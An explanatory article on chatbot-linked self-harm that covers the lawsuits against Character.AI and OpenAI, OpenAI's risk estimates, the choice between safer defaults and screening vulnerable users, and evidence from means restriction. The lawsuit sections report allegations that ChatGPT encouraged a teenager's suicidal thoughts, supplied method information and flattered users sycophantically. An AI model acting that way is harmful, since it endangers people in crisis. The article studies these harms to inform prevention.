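# Means Restriction and Vulnerable-User Screening as Strategies Against Chatbot-Linked Self-Harm

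## Chatbot-linked self-harm and the two strategies

Anyone thinking about suicide or self-harm can call or text 988 in the United States or Canada, call 111 in the United Kingdom, or contact local emergency services elsewhere.

Chatbot-linked self-harm is suicide, attempted suicide or other self-injury that follows relevant conversations with an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT. Since 2024, families have sued chatbot makers over a growing number of such cases, and the makers have added safeguards. Most proposed remedies follow one of two strategies. Developers can change how a chatbot behaves with everyone, or they can try to identify users in danger and treat them differently.

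The first strategy, making chatbots behave more safely for all users, resembles means restriction in public health, which makes a method of suicide harder to obtain or less lethal for a whole population. Suicide rates fell in several countries that tried means restriction, and nobody had to identify the people at risk beforehand. It is an open question whether that record is a reason to put safer behaviour for all chatbot users ahead of screening for vulnerable ones.

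### What "linked" means

The word "linked" means that a person talked to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm and afterwards died or was hurt. It does not mean that the chatbot caused the outcome. People in distress look for somewhere to talk, and many now talk to a chatbot. The conversation may have pushed a person closer to an attempt, delayed the attempt, or made no difference. A transcript cannot show which, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the chatbot.

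A chatbot with enough users will also be linked to some deaths even if it is harmless. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users and their suicide rate is ten per 100,000 a year, which is close to the world average. Then 80,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and an unknown share of those people would have mentioned their suicidal thoughts to it. A harmful chatbot would be linked to more deaths, but nobody could count them all because the conversations come to light only when somebody opens the person's account or devices.

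Transcripts are much better evidence of what a chatbot said than of whether it caused self-harm. If a chatbot agreed with a user that his family would be better off without him, the reply was bad whatever happened next. The developer can fix that without proof of causation, but a court needs such proof before it can award damages for a death.

### The lawsuits

The first of the prominent cases was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a service on which users chat with invented characters, in a federal court in Florida. Her son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide that February, aged 14. Garcia alleged that he had become intensely attached to one of the characters and that the company had marketed an untested product without adequate safeguards. The judge let the case go ahead in May 2025, but a filing of 7 January 2026 shows that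 Garcia settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The defendants settled four other cases as well (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). According to Fortune (2026), the filings contained no admission of liability and no details of the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case.

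Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died. The case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still open. The parents claim wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had looked for information elsewhere, including on another AI platform, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people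 more than 100 times.

Those two accounts are less contradictory than they look. A system can refer a user to a helpline a hundred times and still, between referrals, produce replies that safeguards should have blocked.

Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (too ready to agree with and flatter the user). In February 2026 a judge joined these seven suits, *Raine* and four others into a single proceeding, over the Raines' opposition, and paused them all until a trial judge took charge. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the twelve cases. The petition rests mainly on the plaintiffs' objections to the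 chatbot's design, including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms and features that keep a conversation going.

By July 2026 the proceeding held about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes one brought by a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest concerns Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026 aged 15. His family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and that it neither ended the conversation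 nor alerted emergency services.

A central dispute in the 33 cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must show that a defect caused harm but need not show that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that it provides a service, which would take it outside those rules. *Garcia* has settled and the California plaintiffs are still arguing over which law applies, so the question of causation has not gone to trial.

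State governments have sued on different grounds. Eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, and include failures to discourage suicide among their examples of harm. Because the suits focus on what OpenAI told the public, the states may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

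The plaintiffs as a group do not favour one strategy over the other. Their complaints about memory, mannerisms and flattery concern how ChatGPT treats everyone, while those about ignored flags and emergency services assume that OpenAI could tell, or should have been able to tell, that a particular user was in danger.

### The scale of the problem

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life) or intent. Neither figure can be derived from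 the other, because the second counts messages instead of people and includes implicit indicators.

Both estimates are rough. OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods develop, and explained in a footnote that detecting a useful share of the rare relevant conversations means accepting some false alarms. The 1.2 million will therefore include some people who were in no danger. It will also leave out people who were in danger but wrote nothing explicit.

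In the same post, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met the company's desired behaviour 91% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, against 77% for the version released that August. Automated graders did the scoring, and OpenAI picked the conversations because they were likely to draw out bad replies, so the result does not imply a 9% failure rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who compared 630 responses found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Across the mental health topics in the post, though, the experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable, so the standard itself is somewhat unclear. All of these figures measure the quality of replies, and OpenAI published nothing about what happened to the users afterwards.

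### Defaults, triggers and screening

A system-level default is a way a chatbot behaves with every user, without first judging who they are or how vulnerable they are. Vulnerable-user screening sorts users by estimated risk, using questionnaires, age prediction or analysis of their conversations, so that some can be treated differently. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, which can involve a person the user has named in advance, is closer to screening, as are parts of several state laws.

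Message-triggered responses fall between the two strategies. The software reacts to what a message says, for instance by showing a crisis banner, but attaches no lasting label to the person who wrote it.

An invented case shows how the two strategies differ. Tom has lost his job and is using a chatbot to write application letters. On Monday evening he mentions that he sleeps badly. On Tuesday he writes that his sister would be better off without him, and a few messages later he asks for details about a method of suicide. On Wednesday he asks for help with another letter.

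With a safe default, the chatbot gives Tom no method details on Tuesday, and it would give none to a novelist or a nurse who asked the same thing. It does not agree that his sister would be better off, because its developer trained it not to endorse such statements from anyone. It answers him warmly and suggests someone he could talk to. None of this requires an estimate of how likely Tom is to hurt himself.

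In a message-triggered response, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flags Tom's remark on Tuesday about his sister as a possible sign of risk. He sees a helpline number, and a more careful model may write the next reply. On Wednesday he says nothing similar, so the classifier flags nothing and he gets his letter like any other customer.

With screening, the system considers the three evenings together, possibly with an estimate of Tom's age, and places his account in a higher-risk group. He is still in that group on Wednesday while he works on his letter. The system may close some topics to him, a member of staff may read his conversations, or a relative may receive a message. If the system is right about Tom, screening is the only one of the three approaches that still offers him any help on a day when he says nothing alarming, but if it is wrong, he is still labelled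 as higher-risk.

The borders are less tidy in practice. Even a default depends on reading messages, because the system has to recognise when a question concerns methods of suicide. It differs from a trigger in that it responds to the subject of the request rather than the state of the writer. A more useful test for the other border is whether anything persists. When OpenAI began to pass emotional conversations to a different model in September 2025, its head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, explained that the switch was temporary and happened message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025), which makes it a plain message-triggered response. The safety summaries that OpenAI described in May 2026 are harder to place. They carry context about possible self-harm from one chat into later ones, so that the model can recognise risk that only becomes clear over time. Such a summary is not quite a risk score,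 but it would carry context from Tom's Tuesday chat into his chats on Wednesday.

### Where a safeguard can sit

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, divides the work of AI companies into three layers. At the model layer, developers train the underlying system on examples of good replies and test it with hostile prompts to find bad ones. The product layer is what the user sees and uses, such as crisis banners, helpline links and parental controls. The policy layer covers the company's rules and how people and automated systems enforce them, including the decision to pass a case to a human reviewer.

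The choice of layer affects who gets the protection. AI companies let other firms build products on their models. Those products keep what the model learned in training but don't include banners from the original app. Meta, for example, offers a separate classifier that can block content about suicide and self-harm, but developers who build on its Llama models decide whether to turn it on. A "default for everyone" at the product layer therefore covers only that product's users, not people who use the same model through another company's app.

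OpenAI has acknowledged that the safeguards it trains into its models can degrade over a long conversation. A filter that reads one message at a time can also miss a conversation that worsens gradually. In October 2025, the company reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of long, difficult conversations, by its own definition of a good reply.

Screening depends more on the other two layers, because a risk label has to be stored in an account or a memory, and there has to be a rule for responding to it. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support. OpenAI had cited its users' privacy as the reason for not involving the police.

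### Ideation, attempts, deaths and self-injury

"Self-harm" covers several things, and a safeguard may affect one without affecting the others. Suicidal ideation ranges from a passive wish to be dead to an active plan. An attempt is an act of self-harm with at least some intent to die, whether or not the person dies. Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberate self-harm without that intent, often to relieve acute emotional pain. It is more common than suicidal behaviour, and people who do it have a higher risk of suicide later.

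People also do not move through these in a fixed order. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that someone can move towards crisis and back to stability within a single conversation, which complicates any system designed to give users a lasting label.

Clinicians treat the two kinds of self-harm differently. In dialectical behaviour therapy, one of the better-tested treatments, patients who injure themselves without wanting to die learn other ways to bear distress. Suicidal patients may also need a safety plan (a written list of warning signs, coping strategies and people to contact) and steps to keep lethal means out of reach. A chatbot that withholds information about suicide methods does little for someone in the first group, who is not looking for a way to die. A helpline banner might reach that person, or they might think it is meant for someone else.

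Deaths and attempts can also diverge. In the United States, women attempt suicide more often than men but die by it less often. Whether an attempt ends in death depends partly on the method's case fatality, the share of attempts by that method that are fatal. A safeguard that steers people away from deadlier methods could save lives even if the number of attempts stayed level or rose and no one became less suicidal.

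## What restricting lethal means has done to suicide rates

Researchers have studied means restriction for about fifty years, and much of the evidence for it comes from two national cases. Carbon monoxide was removed from household gas in England and Wales, mostly during the 1960s, and Sri Lanka began a series of bans on its most toxic pesticides in 1984. The overall suicide rate fell substantially in both places.

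### Domestic gas in England and Wales

In the 1950s British homes used coal gas, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. From 1958 the industry gradually reduced the carbon monoxide, and natural gas, which has none, later replaced coal gas. Because the industry was not trying to prevent suicide, it did not time the changes to follow a year with unusually many suicides. This makes the case more useful as evidence, since governments often act on a problem when it is at its worst, and a rate at its peak tends to fall afterwards whatever anybody does.

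In 1962–63 gas accounted for about 43% of suicides in England and Wales. By 1970–71 the rate of suicide by gas had fallen by more than four-fifths and the overall suicide rate by a third. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021), a review of 62 studies of restrictions on poisons, gives the underlying rates.

In the classic analysis, *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, Kreitman (1976) split the figures by age and sex and found that gas suicides fell steeply in every group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. He then checked whether the decline was real. The international rules for classifying causes of death had changed during the period, and coroners might have recorded some suicides as accidents, so he examined the effect of the new rules and the trend in accidental deaths.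 He also considered who had died by gas and how often people used it in attempts they survived. He concluded that a simple causal explanation was likely, and that neither better psychiatric services nor the work of voluntary agencies could have produced such changes.

It is also hard to see how the economy could have caused suicide to fall by a third, because unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971, and in earlier British experience suicide had risen with unemployment. Kreitman and Platt's *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* excluded gas deaths and found that the remaining suicides still followed unemployment, with a correlation of 0.88 between 1955 and 1980. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since any two series that drift upwards for 25 years will correlate strongly. The correlation was 0.70 for the shorter period from 1964 to 1974.

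Ashford and Lawrence (1976), in *Aspects of the Epidemiology of Suicide in England and Wales*, studied more than 160 local authorities and found that suicide rates peaked in 1963 and then declined steadily. The fall in gas poisonings matched almost all of the decline.

A later re-analysis, *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000), tracked each method separately from 1950 to 1975. Among women and younger men, a rise in fatal overdoses offset part of the benefit of cleaner gas. Among older men, who had the largest fall in total suicides, deaths by every other method except overdose also fell. Cleaner gas cannot explain those declines, so something else must also have been helping older men, and a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the gas programme's effect on them.

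The reverse had happened in England and Wales a generation earlier, when gas suicide became common. Between 1919 and 1935, the male rate of suicide by gassing rose from 1.1 to 8.5 per 100,000, according to the study *Suicide epidemics*. The male rate for all other methods changed little, from 21.0 to 20.1, so the total rose from 22.1 to 28.6. Those years included the Depression, but if hardship had been the main cause, suicides by other methods should have risen too. The use of gas seems to have increased total suicides between the wars, and its removal reduced them in the 1960s.

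### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka's suicide rate peaked at about 47 per 100,000 in 1995, one of the highest in the world. Pesticides, which many small farmers kept at home, accounted for roughly four-fifths of the deaths. The government banned two of the most dangerous products in 1984, restricted all pesticides in the World Health Organization's most toxic class in 1995, and banned another product in 1998. *Prospective policy analysis*, a study of how the country made its policy on self-poisoning, reports that the suicide rate had roughly halved to 24 per 100,000 by 2005.

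The timing is weaker evidence here than in Britain, because the main restrictions arrived just as the rate peaked. Besides the bans, a presidential committee formed in 1996 produced a national suicide prevention strategy in 1998, the government changed the law, and hospitals improved their treatment of poisoning. Researchers judged from trends in unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce and the civil war that none of these was likely to explain the decline.

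The age pattern helps somewhat to sort this out. Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues (2014), in *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, found that the decline fitted a period effect better than a cohort effect. Something seems to have changed for people of all ages at around the same time, rather than one generation being less prone to suicide than the last. A national ban would have that effect, but so would better hospitals. The same study found that rates among people aged 17 to 25 were already falling in the early 1980s, when the bans had hardly begun. Rates fell in every age group only after the entire class of the most toxic pesticides had been removed.

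Sri Lanka's second round of bans, which phased out three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011, offers a cleaner test. In *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017) compared suicide rates after these bans with the rates predicted from the earlier trend. They used a statistical procedure to find when that trend had become steady, which was 2001. They then fitted a model to the years from 2001 to 2010, allowing for age and sex, and extended its trend to 2015. Finally, they divided the observed rate in each year after the bans by the predicted rate.

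Between 2011 and 2015, the pesticide suicide rate fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, and the total suicide rate fell from 18.3 to 14.3. In 2015 the pesticide rate was 51% lower than predicted. The total rate was 14% lower than predicted, or 495 fewer deaths that year (95% confidence interval 191 to 828). The effect on the total rate was smaller partly because suicides by other methods were higher than predicted.

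The 14% gap from the prediction matters more than the 21 or 22% fall in the suicide rate, from 18.3 to 14.3, because the rate had already been declining for years. On the old trend, it would have reached about 16.6 by 2015 without any new bans, so the bans can be credited with somewhat more than half of the fall. Even that estimate depends on the start date, since counting from 2008, when the phase-out started, puts the 2015 total 26% below the prediction instead of 14%. Suicides were lower than predicted in both cases, but a single figure for lives saved is incomplete without the range.

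Knipe and colleagues argue that neither falling unemployment nor better health care would produce the step change that they saw in pesticide deaths. This argument is stronger against unemployment than against health care. The ratio of observed to predicted pesticide suicides went from 0.90 in 2011 to 0.72, 0.59, 0.52 and finally 0.49, which looks more gradual than a step change. A phased ban would produce a gradual decline as old stocks ran out, but so might steadily improving treatment of poisoning. A general move away from pesticides is a weaker explanation, because farmers' use of them partly recovered in 2013 while the deaths kept falling. Knipe and colleagues also warn that two trends in a single country can coincide by chance, and that nobody has tested the reliability of the police records behind the suicide figures.

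Most researchers find the evidence persuasive because several rounds of bans, years apart, were each followed by an improvement, and other countries have had similar results. A later study of Sri Lankan poisonings, *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka following the 2008–2014* bans, cites an estimate of 93,000 lives saved since 1995. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened without the bans, and this one starts from the peak. The decline has since levelled off. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic and Lockdowns on Self-Poisoning and Suicide* reports 18,979 suicides in Sri Lanka between 2016 and 2021, or about 3,160 a year, with little change from year to year.

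A randomised trial in 180 Sri Lankan villages tested secure storage for pesticides and found no effect on self-poisoning or suicide, as the University of Bristol's *Highly hazardous pesticides* explains. Randomised trials are very rare in this field, so a null result from one this large deserves attention. A locked box protects people only while the household keeps it locked, and someone in the household has the key. A ban changes what shops sell, so it doesn't depend on a family taking precautions during a crisis.

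### How it might work

A restriction can prevent an attempt, delay it, or lead the person to a method that is less likely to kill. The third effect can reduce deaths even if nobody becomes less suicidal. Suppose 1,000 people a year poison themselves with a product that kills 40% of those who take it, so 400 die. If a ban means the same 1,000 people instead take a product that kills 10%, 100 die.

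In Samoa, suicides rose after one pesticide arrived and fell after the government banned it, but attempts did not follow the same course, according to *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*. In Sri Lanka, self-poisoning remained a heavy burden on hospitals even as deaths declined. Azrael and Miller, in *Reducing suicide without affecting underlying mental health*, treat Sri Lanka as one of the strongest arguments that suicide rates can fall substantially without any improvement in underlying mental health.

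The bigger hope is that restriction prevents some attempts, and that people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. This hope depends on three claims about suicidal people.

Restricting lethal means may prevent suicides partly because many suicidal crises are short. If someone cannot act during the worst hour, the impulse may pass. *Suicide Prevention Through Means Restriction*, Daigle's review of research on whether people switch to other methods, concludes that crises are very often short-lived. Most self-poisoning in Asia also appears to be impulsive. However, much of the evidence about the last hours before an attempt comes from survivors. People who planned for weeks and chose a deadlier method are less likely to survive to be interviewed, so these accounts probably make suicide look more impulsive than it is. A short crisis can also recur, and someone who decides within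 ten minutes may have thought about suicide for years.

The second claim is that people often have one method in mind and do not readily turn to another. The older men in the British data are good evidence for this. They had an alternative at home, because doctors prescribed medicines that were dangerous in overdose to them more often than to younger men, but Gunnell and colleagues found only a slight rise in fatal overdoses among them. Evidence from Sri Lanka suggests that some people have no strong preference for a method. In interviews there, 85% of survivors of self-poisoning said they had chosen the method because it was accessible, according to Our World in Data's *Bans on highly toxic pesticides could be an effective way to save* (2025). Someone who chooses for that reason might use the next most accessible method instead, in which case the benefit of a ban depends on that method being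 less deadly. Both patterns favour restriction, but for different reasons, and the evidence does not show how common each one is.

The last claim, that most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, has the strongest numerical support. Our World in Data cites a combined analysis of 177 studies with figures of 1.6% within one year and 3.6% within five. These figures almost certainly count deaths. The article describes them as the share who tried again, but repeat attempts are much more common than that. If so, more than 96% of survivors had not died by suicide five years later, so people whose lives are saved during a crisis usually do not die by suicide for at least that long.

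The same figure also implies that survivors of an attempt face something like seventy times the ordinary risk of suicide. At a typical rate of ten suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 0.05% of the general population would die by suicide over five years. Survivors therefore need help that no ban provides. They also include many people whose method was unlikely to kill them and some who did not want to die, so those whom a restriction saves from a much deadlier method might do worse afterwards than survivors as a group.

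The three claims explain why a fall in the total suicide rate is plausible, but none is established well enough to predict how much a given restriction would achieve. The national figures don't depend on all three being true.

### The wider record

The success of two cases could be due to luck. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) examined how far the results generalise in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews). They searched four groups of databases, screened about 4,500 titles and kept 20 systematic reviews, covering 179 separate studies from 32 countries. They did not pool the results into one number because many of the reviews included the same studies.

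Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality. A review received this rating if it had two or more serious weaknesses on a standard checklist, usually the lack of a protocol registered in advance and the lack of a list explaining why each rejected study was left out. Several of the reviews were written before registration was expected. The rating is a reason to distrust how reviewers selected and summarised the studies, but it does not prove that the restrictions failed. Most of the 179 studies are observational, which also weakens the evidence, and Steeg and colleagues did not reassess them all.

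The verdict differs a great deal from one kind of restriction to another.

**Barriers at jumping sites** have the largest effects. The best review pooled 12 studies and found an incidence rate ratio of 0.09 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.27), meaning the rate of deaths was about 91% lower after the change than before it. Ten reviews examined such barriers, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because they contain only 22 studies between them, mostly of the same few places. Their overlap was 35% on the measure Steeg and colleagues used, where anything above 15% is very high. The large percentages also describe deaths at one site, which are a small part of any country's total. Screen doors on railway platforms also have good results, but from few studies.

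**Pesticide bans** have the best evidence for lowering the total suicide rate. It comes mainly from *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (Rubbo, Tu and colleagues, 2025), one of the few reviews with a high quality rating. In the better studies it covers, pesticide suicides fell by 28% to 61% and all suicides by 7% to 45%. Some of those studies accounted for existing trends. Bans worked better than requiring buyers to hold a licence. Pesticides are also the only class of means with much evidence from poorer countries, where most suicides happen.

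**Limits on medicine pack sizes** have a more modest record. In 1998, Britain limited how much of a common painkiller a customer could buy at once. Hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11% to 31% in five of six early studies, but the early evidence on deaths was mixed and covered only a year or two. Later studies found fewer deaths. Lim and colleagues estimate that suicides involving the painkiller fell by about 40% within roughly five years, although it remains a common drug in overdoses. These results suggest that a year or two is too soon to judge a restriction.

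**Firearm laws** have small effects on suicide rates, and the evidence is weak. Five of the six reviews on the subject were of critically low quality, and the oldest was inconclusive about whether the laws had any effect on suicide. Azrael and Miller point out that people who live in a home with a gun have a consistently higher risk of suicide. One explanation for the laws' small effects despite this risk is that most of them change access only slightly. A waiting period or background check affects the next purchase but not guns already in the home. Steeg and colleagues add that data on gun ownership are poor and that many households own several guns.

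*Systematic review of the impact of interventions changing access to lethal means* (Shank, Smolenski and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter standard, including only studies that followed a comparison group over the same period, such as American states that had not passed a law. Of 8,522 records, 36 articles qualified. Most concerned firearms, and tighter firearm rules were associated with "a small reduction, if any" in suicide deaths. For other methods, the results were few, mixed or inconclusive. No high-quality randomised trial met the criteria.

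Means restriction therefore looks much less effective in controlled studies than in the British gas case. But when a whole country changes its gas supply or bans a pesticide, no unaffected part of the country is left for comparison, so simple before-and-after studies of the most thorough restrictions don't count as controlled. The controlled studies mostly cover partial measures that differ from state to state, so it would be fairer to conclude that partial restrictions do little than that restriction in general does little. The national studies could still be much better. Only four of the 62 that Lim and colleagues reviewed used an interrupted time series, a method that models the trend before and after a change instead of comparing two points.

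### Why the method has to be common

Restricting a method cannot prevent more deaths than the method was causing. Eliminating a method that accounts for 5% of suicides can lower the total by at most 5%, and suicide rates often change by more than that for other reasons. Lim and colleagues found that restriction helped most where the method was both common and highly lethal.

Domestic gas is a good example because many countries detoxified it. The table below uses the rates Lim and colleagues collected. The third column shows how far the total would have fallen if nothing but gas suicides had changed.

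| Place and period | Gas suicides as a share of all suicides beforehand | Expected change in total from gas alone | Actual change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 1962–1975 | 46% | −44% | −10% |
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 43% | −36% | −33% |
| Northern Ireland, 1964–1988 | 38% | −38% | +79% |
| Netherlands, 1962–1973 | 21% | −21% | +31% |
| Switzerland, 1954–1965 | 16% | −8% | −18% |
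| Australia, 1960–1970 | 13% | −8% | +17% |
| West Germany, 1963–1976 | 12% | −11% | +12% |
| Japan, 1969–1982 | 8% | −3% | +20% |
| United States, 1950–1970 | 6% | −6% | +2% |
| Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | 4% | −4% | +34% |

In Belgium and Japan, less toxic domestic gas would have reduced total suicides by only 3% or 4%, even if nobody had switched to another method. That reduction would not have been visible in the national totals, which rose by 20% or more. In England and Wales, the expected fall was so large that almost all of it appeared in the national total.

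England and Wales, which textbooks often cite, is the most favourable of the three cases at the top of the table, where gas was most common. Gas was just as common a method in Scotland, but the total there fell by only a tenth. In Northern Ireland the total fell until 1973 and then rose during years of civil conflict. Restricting a common method can have a large effect, but it doesn't always. Suicides by other methods rose in most of these places, and whether people switched or those methods were becoming more common anyway is a separate question.

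The same reasoning helps explain several disappointing results. In five of the six studies of firearm restrictions covered by one review of youth suicide, firearm suicides fell but total suicides did not, possibly because few young people in those countries used guns. India banned a widely used pesticide in 2011, and the total rate fell only slightly. According to *Suicide by pesticide poisoning in India*, many other highly hazardous pesticides stayed on sale, so people could easily switch to something as dangerous. Sri Lanka, by contrast, had removed the entire most toxic class of pesticides.

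For chatbots, the equivalent of the table's second column would be the share of suicides in which a chatbot supplied something the person needed and could not easily have found elsewhere. Nobody has measured that share. If it is small, even a perfect safeguard for every user would not noticeably change a national suicide rate, so a flat rate would not prove that the safeguard had failed.

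## The case for safer defaults for every user

The main advantage of safer chatbot defaults, as with Britain's cleaner gas, is that they cover every user, including people who hide their suicidal thoughts, those who do not have any yet, and those whom a screening system would have wrongly cleared.

Saltz and Leibowicz note that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, and that some hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. If a chatbot were known to flag its users, they would have the same reason to hide these thoughts from it. Withholding method details from everyone doesn't give users a reason to do so.

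### Rose's two strategies

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave this argument its standard form in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985). A high-risk strategy involves finding and treating the individuals most likely to fall ill. A population strategy lowers everybody's risk, usually by a little. Rose pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. For example, Down's syndrome is much more likely in the babies of older mothers, but mothers under 30 still had about half of the affected babies because they had most of the babies overall.

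Most suicides can occur among people at lower risk because there are many more of them. For example, a chatbot might have a million users, 5% of whom have ten times the suicide risk of the rest. If the rest die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, there will be 95 deaths a year among the 950,000 lower-risk users and 50 among the 50,000 high-risk users. Even a screening programme that correctly identified every high-risk user would therefore miss about two thirds of the people who die.

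A default that prevented a tenth of all these deaths would save 14 or 15 lives a year. To save as many, a screening programme that found every high-risk user would have to prevent 29% of the deaths in that group. If it found only half of those users, it would have to prevent 58% of the deaths among those it found.

These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on how concentrated the risk is. If a fraction *p* of users has *k* times the risk of everyone else, their share of the deaths is *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*). With *p* at 5%, that share is half when *k* is 19 and 72% when *k* is 50, so a test that picked out a group at high enough risk would reverse the argument. But the groups at highest risk tend to be small. Recent survivors of a suicide attempt have roughly seventy times the ordinary risk, but if they made up 0.5% of users, they would account for only about a quarter of the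 deaths.

The comparison also assumes that a default lowers risk by the same proportion in both groups, which may overstate the benefit to low-risk users. They may never raise a subject that the default covers, in which case most of the benefit would go to people already at high risk. Even then, the default would help those people without anyone having to identify them first.

Rose also warned that research can miss a cause that affects everybody. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he argued, studies comparing people with and without lung cancer would suggest that the disease was genetic. Similarly, if a chatbot flatters all its users, comparing those who died with those who did not could reveal differences in their mental health but miss the flattery. Investigators might then blame a few users' vulnerability for a problem that the developer could have fixed for everyone.

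The main drawback of a population strategy is what Rose called the prevention paradox, in which a measure does a lot for a population but offers little to each person in it. Almost none of a chatbot's users would ever have used method details to hurt themselves, so almost none benefit when the chatbot withholds those details, and a few lose information they had a good reason to want. In a 1981 article on heart disease, Rose suggested that a preventive measure that removes an unnatural hazard can usually be presumed safe, but one that adds something new to people's lives needs much stronger evidence.

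Hardly anyone needs a chatbot to describe suicide methods or agree that life is hopeless, so a developer can stop both by default without waiting for proof that this will save lives. Many people like a chatbot that remembers them or talks like a friend. Removing these features could hurt some of them, so a developer should want better evidence before doing it to everyone.

### The candidate defaults

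Withholding method details is the most widely accepted default. The chatbot refuses to give them, whatever the user's reason, because it can't check that reason. Saltz and Leibowicz compared six big developers and found that, as of February 2026, only DeepSeek had no published policy on self-harm. The other five took different approaches. If a filter rated a prompt as very likely to concern self-harm, Google's policy was for Gemini to refer the user to crisis resources and say nothing more. ChatGPT would keep talking, and might offer a grounding exercise (a way of calming down by attending to one's surroundings). Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation can itself be harmful because it abandons someone in crisis.

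A second default is to avoid affirming hopelessness. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. A model can therefore learn to agree with almost anything, including a user's belief that he is a burden to his family. A good therapist would acknowledge his pain but question that belief. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that it was using automated audits to find and reduce this kind of agreement in Claude.

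Developers could also limit very long sessions. ChatGPT has built-in reminders to take a break, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*. A reminder is a weak safeguard because, like the locked pesticide boxes in Sri Lanka, it only works if the user acts, and someone in distress late at night may not.

Restricting memory is harder to judge. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that memory can carry delusional or hopeless thinking from one conversation into the next and deepen a user's dependence on the chatbot. But memory can also help a chatbot track how someone is doing. OpenAI's parental controls let a parent switch off a teenager's memory feature, while its safety summaries carry signs of risk from one chat to another. Erasing everything between sessions would remove the warning signs along with the unhealthy attachment.

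The last restriction is to make chatbots less like companions. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. It restricts content about suicide, self-harm and romance, and does not suggest that it has personal feelings (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*).

Character.AI went further, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit their chats to two hours a day until then. They could still use its characters for more structured activities, such as making stories. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties (*An Update on Character.ai* (2026)). On 2 December it announced a winning bidder for the platform, and its chief executive said that the new owner was committed to its safety standards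 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The new owner will decide whether to keep the restriction on minors.

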